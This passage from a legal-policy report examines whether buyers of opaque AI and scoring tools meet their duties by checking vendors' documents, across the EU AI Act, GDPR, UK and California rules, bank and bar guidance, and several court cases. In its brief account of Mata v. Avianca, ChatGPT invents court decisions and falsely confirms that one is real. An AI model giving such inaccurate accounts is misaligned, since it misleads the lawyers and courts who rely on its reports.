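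Some buyers seem unprepared for even the simplest of these duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume it is enough.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). New York's hiring law, by contrast, lets employers avoid an audit by giving a person the main role in the decision. A buyer can take on the vendor's duties under the AI Act, for example by putting its own brand on a high-risk system or by creating an AI agent to sift CVs.

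*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which researchers wrote with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, points out that a vendor that builds its product on another company's model is responsible for the finished system's compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate it. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that the technical standard on accuracy does not set a minimum level. Vendors mostly assess their own systems, so the declaration of conformity that a European buyer receives is usually just another statement by the vendor.

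These rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, such as medical devices.

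Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 are also exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Vendors and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A European town that bought a fraud-scoring system today could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties applied.

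### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

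An organisation can avoid these rules if a human takes the decision, so it has a reason to describe its staff as decision-makers. Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018 warn against inventing human involvement to avoid the rules. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that a vendor only supplies a score and its customer makes the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone.

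The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A government minister may specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

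Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change in UK law, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from generally prohibiting significant automated decisions to permitting them with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

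The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers need someone who can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

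California has a more specific test in regulations that its privacy agency completed in 2025. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses already using it have until January 2027 to comply.

| Law | What makes a decision automated | What a person must do to change that |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | It rests solely on automated processing | Have the authority and competence to change it, and consider all relevant data (regulators' guidelines) |
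| UK 2025 Act, general rule | No meaningful human involvement | The Act does not specify |
| UK 2025 Act, intelligence services | No opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it | Have the opportunity |
| California regulations | The business uses the output without human involvement | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision |

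Suppose a reviewer has thirty seconds for each case and almost always approves the system's recommendation without opening the file. This reviewer would satisfy the rule for British intelligence services, because they could object. They would fail California's test by ignoring the information in the file, and would probably fail the general tests in the UK and the EU.

None of these tests requires an organisation to check its vendor. The vendor's documents matter only indirectly, for example if a reviewer in California needs them to interpret a score. The tests also cover the reviewer's position and effort but not their accuracy, so a reviewer could pass all of them and still miss most of the wrong scores.

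The tests may not apply to a fraud unit. Opening an investigation might not affect a family significantly enough for them to apply, though stopping its benefits would. California's regulations also cover businesses rather than counties.

### Explanations and trade secrets

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The customer, known in court as CK, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this rating. The company said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

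According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the referring Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. The score Dun & Bradstreet had given CK showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Austrian court feared that the right to information would be useless if nobody could check whether a company's answer was correct. Its expert recommended disclosing the formula, the value assigned to each fact about CK, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers.

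The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. It held that a complex formula does not satisfy this right, because an ordinary person cannot understand it. Its *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

A counterfactual explanation of a fraud score might read, "With one address in the past year instead of three, your score would have been 71 rather than 87." A county with black-box access could work this out by changing the number of addresses and running the file again, but it could not confirm that the vendor had described the procedure correctly.

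A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person who asked for it may see. EU law does not allow a rule that trade secrets always take priority, even when the secret belongs to a third party. A buyer therefore cannot refuse every request just because its vendor wants to keep the method secret.

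This is an example of the outside body Pasquale recommended, one that can examine a system without publishing its secrets. The ruling helps the person affected more than the overseer, because it gives the phone operator no right to see how Dun & Bradstreet's score works. An operator that wants this information still has to negotiate for it.

### Guidance for banks and lawyers

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models banks use to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. The regulators told banks to manage vendors' models by the same principles as their own, with some adjustments for what the banks could not see.

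A bank was supposed to obtain evidence from the vendor, including how the model worked, what it was for, how well it had done in tests and where it was unreliable. The bank then had to validate its own use of the model. If the vendor withheld the code, the guidance recommended relying more on other methods, such as sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the output changes) and benchmarking (comparing the output with results from another model or data source). Banks were also expected to compare predictions with their own outcomes, keep some expertise in-house and plan for losing access to the product.

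This comes close to rejecting the sceptic's second premise. The regulators accepted that a bank might never see inside a model, and gave it review tasks it could do from outside. They treated the vendor's documents as the start of that review. Guidance from 2023 on third parties repeats that hiring another company does not reduce a bank's responsibility.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter and more flexible version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems developers are least able to explain, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Banks still have a general duty to manage the risks of these systems, but they no longer have model guidance on how to do so.

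The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the profession's existing rules, such as those on competence, confidentiality and supervision, to lawyers' use of generative AI. It is not binding, since each state regulates its own lawyers, but state bars often follow the association's lead. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can do and where it fails, but they do not have to become experts in the technology. They may need to update that understanding as the tool changes.

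Part of the advice is ordinary vendor due diligence. Lawyers should read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has, and find out who can see what they type into it. If the tool learns from its users' inputs, lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

The opinion requires a separate check on the output, and how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts might not have to read them all after comparing the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the originals and finding them accurate, which is in effect local validation.

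In a New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking ChatGPT was a poor way to check the cases, because the lawyers could have looked up each one in a legal database.

### Who is liable for a biased or faulty tool

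Under US discrimination law, how carefully an employer chose its software matters less. An employer can be liable for a hiring test that excludes a much larger share of one group than another, even unintentionally, unless it can justify the test. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, advised employers to ask vendors whether they had tested for such effects. It warned that the employer could still be liable if the vendor's answer was wrong.

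The EEOC removed this advice from its website in January 2025, and the federal government has since stopped prioritizing cases about unintentional discrimination. But the statute has not changed, and rejected applicants can still sue.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software vendor, instead of the employers that rejected him. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it was not the employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

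In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main discrimination claims against Workday to continue. The laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and the judge reasoned that Workday could count as an agent because employers had allegedly delegated to its software the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age-discrimination claim if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

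Neither order decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. But if the reasoning holds, a vendor could be liable alongside its customers, which would give it a reason to test its product and keep the results. The vendor's liability would not protect an employer that had relied on its assurances.

California law gives somewhat more weight to an employer's precautions. Under state employment regulations in force since October 2025, evidence of testing for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence, as are the quality, scope and date of the testing and the employer's response to the results. An employer that has a three-year-old report from its vendor and did nothing with it would therefore have a weak defence.

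Where a tool injures someone, a court may ask whether the deployer was negligent. Htin uses a well-known formula for this, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose a county could detect a bad fraud score by checking 100 files, at a cost of $40,000 in investigators' time. Without the check, there is a 10% chance that it will needlessly investigate 3,900 honest families, at a cost to them of $150 each. P × L is then 0.1 × $585,000, or $58,500, so by this formula the county should have checked. (Governments often have some legal immunity, so this county might not have to pay.)

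Htin doubts that the formula works well for opaque AI. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify each result, and B "effectively approaches infinity". This is true of a single scan, but the hospital could compare a few hundred past results with later biopsies at a finite cost. Htin proposes making deployers responsible for designing a workable role for their overseers. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they showed that they had followed a recognised risk-management process.

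The American Medical Association also argues that developers and health systems should be responsible for their own parts, because much of what happens to a tool is outside a doctor's control (reported in Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

### Two courts on secret scores

The US Constitution bars governments, but not private buyers, from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process, which usually includes a fair chance to contest the evidence. Two courts have reached different conclusions about what due process requires when the evidence is a score from a company that keeps its method secret.

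In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge had mentioned Loomis's high score on COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the vendor would not disclose how COMPAS weighed the factors.

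The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the score, and the sentencing judge had other reasons for the decision. The court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also receive written warnings that:

- the vendor keeps its method secret
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
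- some studies had raised concerns that it rates minority offenders as too risky
- users need to keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change
- its makers did not design it for sentencing.

The second warning describes work the state could have done itself, since it had records of its own offenders. The court let judges keep using the score before anyone had done this work. The warnings may make a judge more cautious in general, but they do not help the judge recognise a defendant whose score is too high. They resemble a model card that lists a system's limits without error rates.

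In the Houston case, the city's school district used a system from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. Teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not verify or audit them. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, which discouraged the district from fixing errors.

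In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. The judge did not think the teachers were necessarily entitled to SAS's secrets, but if the company kept them, the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The case settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

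The rulings differ partly because of the role each score played. In Wisconsin the score was officially one consideration among several, whereas in Houston a low score could be the main reason a teacher lost a job. Loomis could also correct a wrong fact about himself, but a Houston teacher had no practical way to find an error in the calculation. Neither ruling settles the question nationally, because *Loomis* is the final decision of a state's highest court on its own facts and the Houston ruling only allowed a claim to proceed.

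The Houston ruling has the clearer lesson for a buyer. Even if the district had collected every document that SAS was willing to provide, teachers could still have had no way to prove that a score was wrong. A county that used its fraud score to stop benefits would have a similar problem, because the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state cuts off their payments. A family can contest what an investigator concludes from its bank records, but a score of 87 gives it nothing specific to contest.

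### Sufficient, necessary or no defence

Few of these regimes accept a review of the vendor's papers as enough, though several require one.

| Rule | Status of vendor checks | What else the buyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, before use | Close to sufficient | Assign competent people; no duty to test accuracy |
| *Loomis* | Not required | Give judges warnings and limit the weight of the score |
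| EU AI Act, during use | Necessary only | Monitor, report and suspend |
| 2011 bank guidance | Necessary only | Validate the model on the bank's own use |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Necessary only | Verify outputs as the task requires |
| California employment regulations | Relevant evidence | Act on the results of testing |
| Tests of human involvement in the EU, the UK and California | Mostly irrelevant | Have a person with real authority consider the case |
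| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | No defence | Explain the decision, or submit the secret to an authority or court |
| Federal discrimination law | No defence in itself | Avoid or justify the discriminatory effect |
| Houston teachers' case | Probably no defence | Give people a way to contest the score |

Vendor checks count most under the rules that apply before anyone has been harmed, and least once a person challenges a decision. The banking and legal guidance, which falls in between, calls for buyers to test what they have bought. But no rule in the table would require the American county to test its fraud score before using it.
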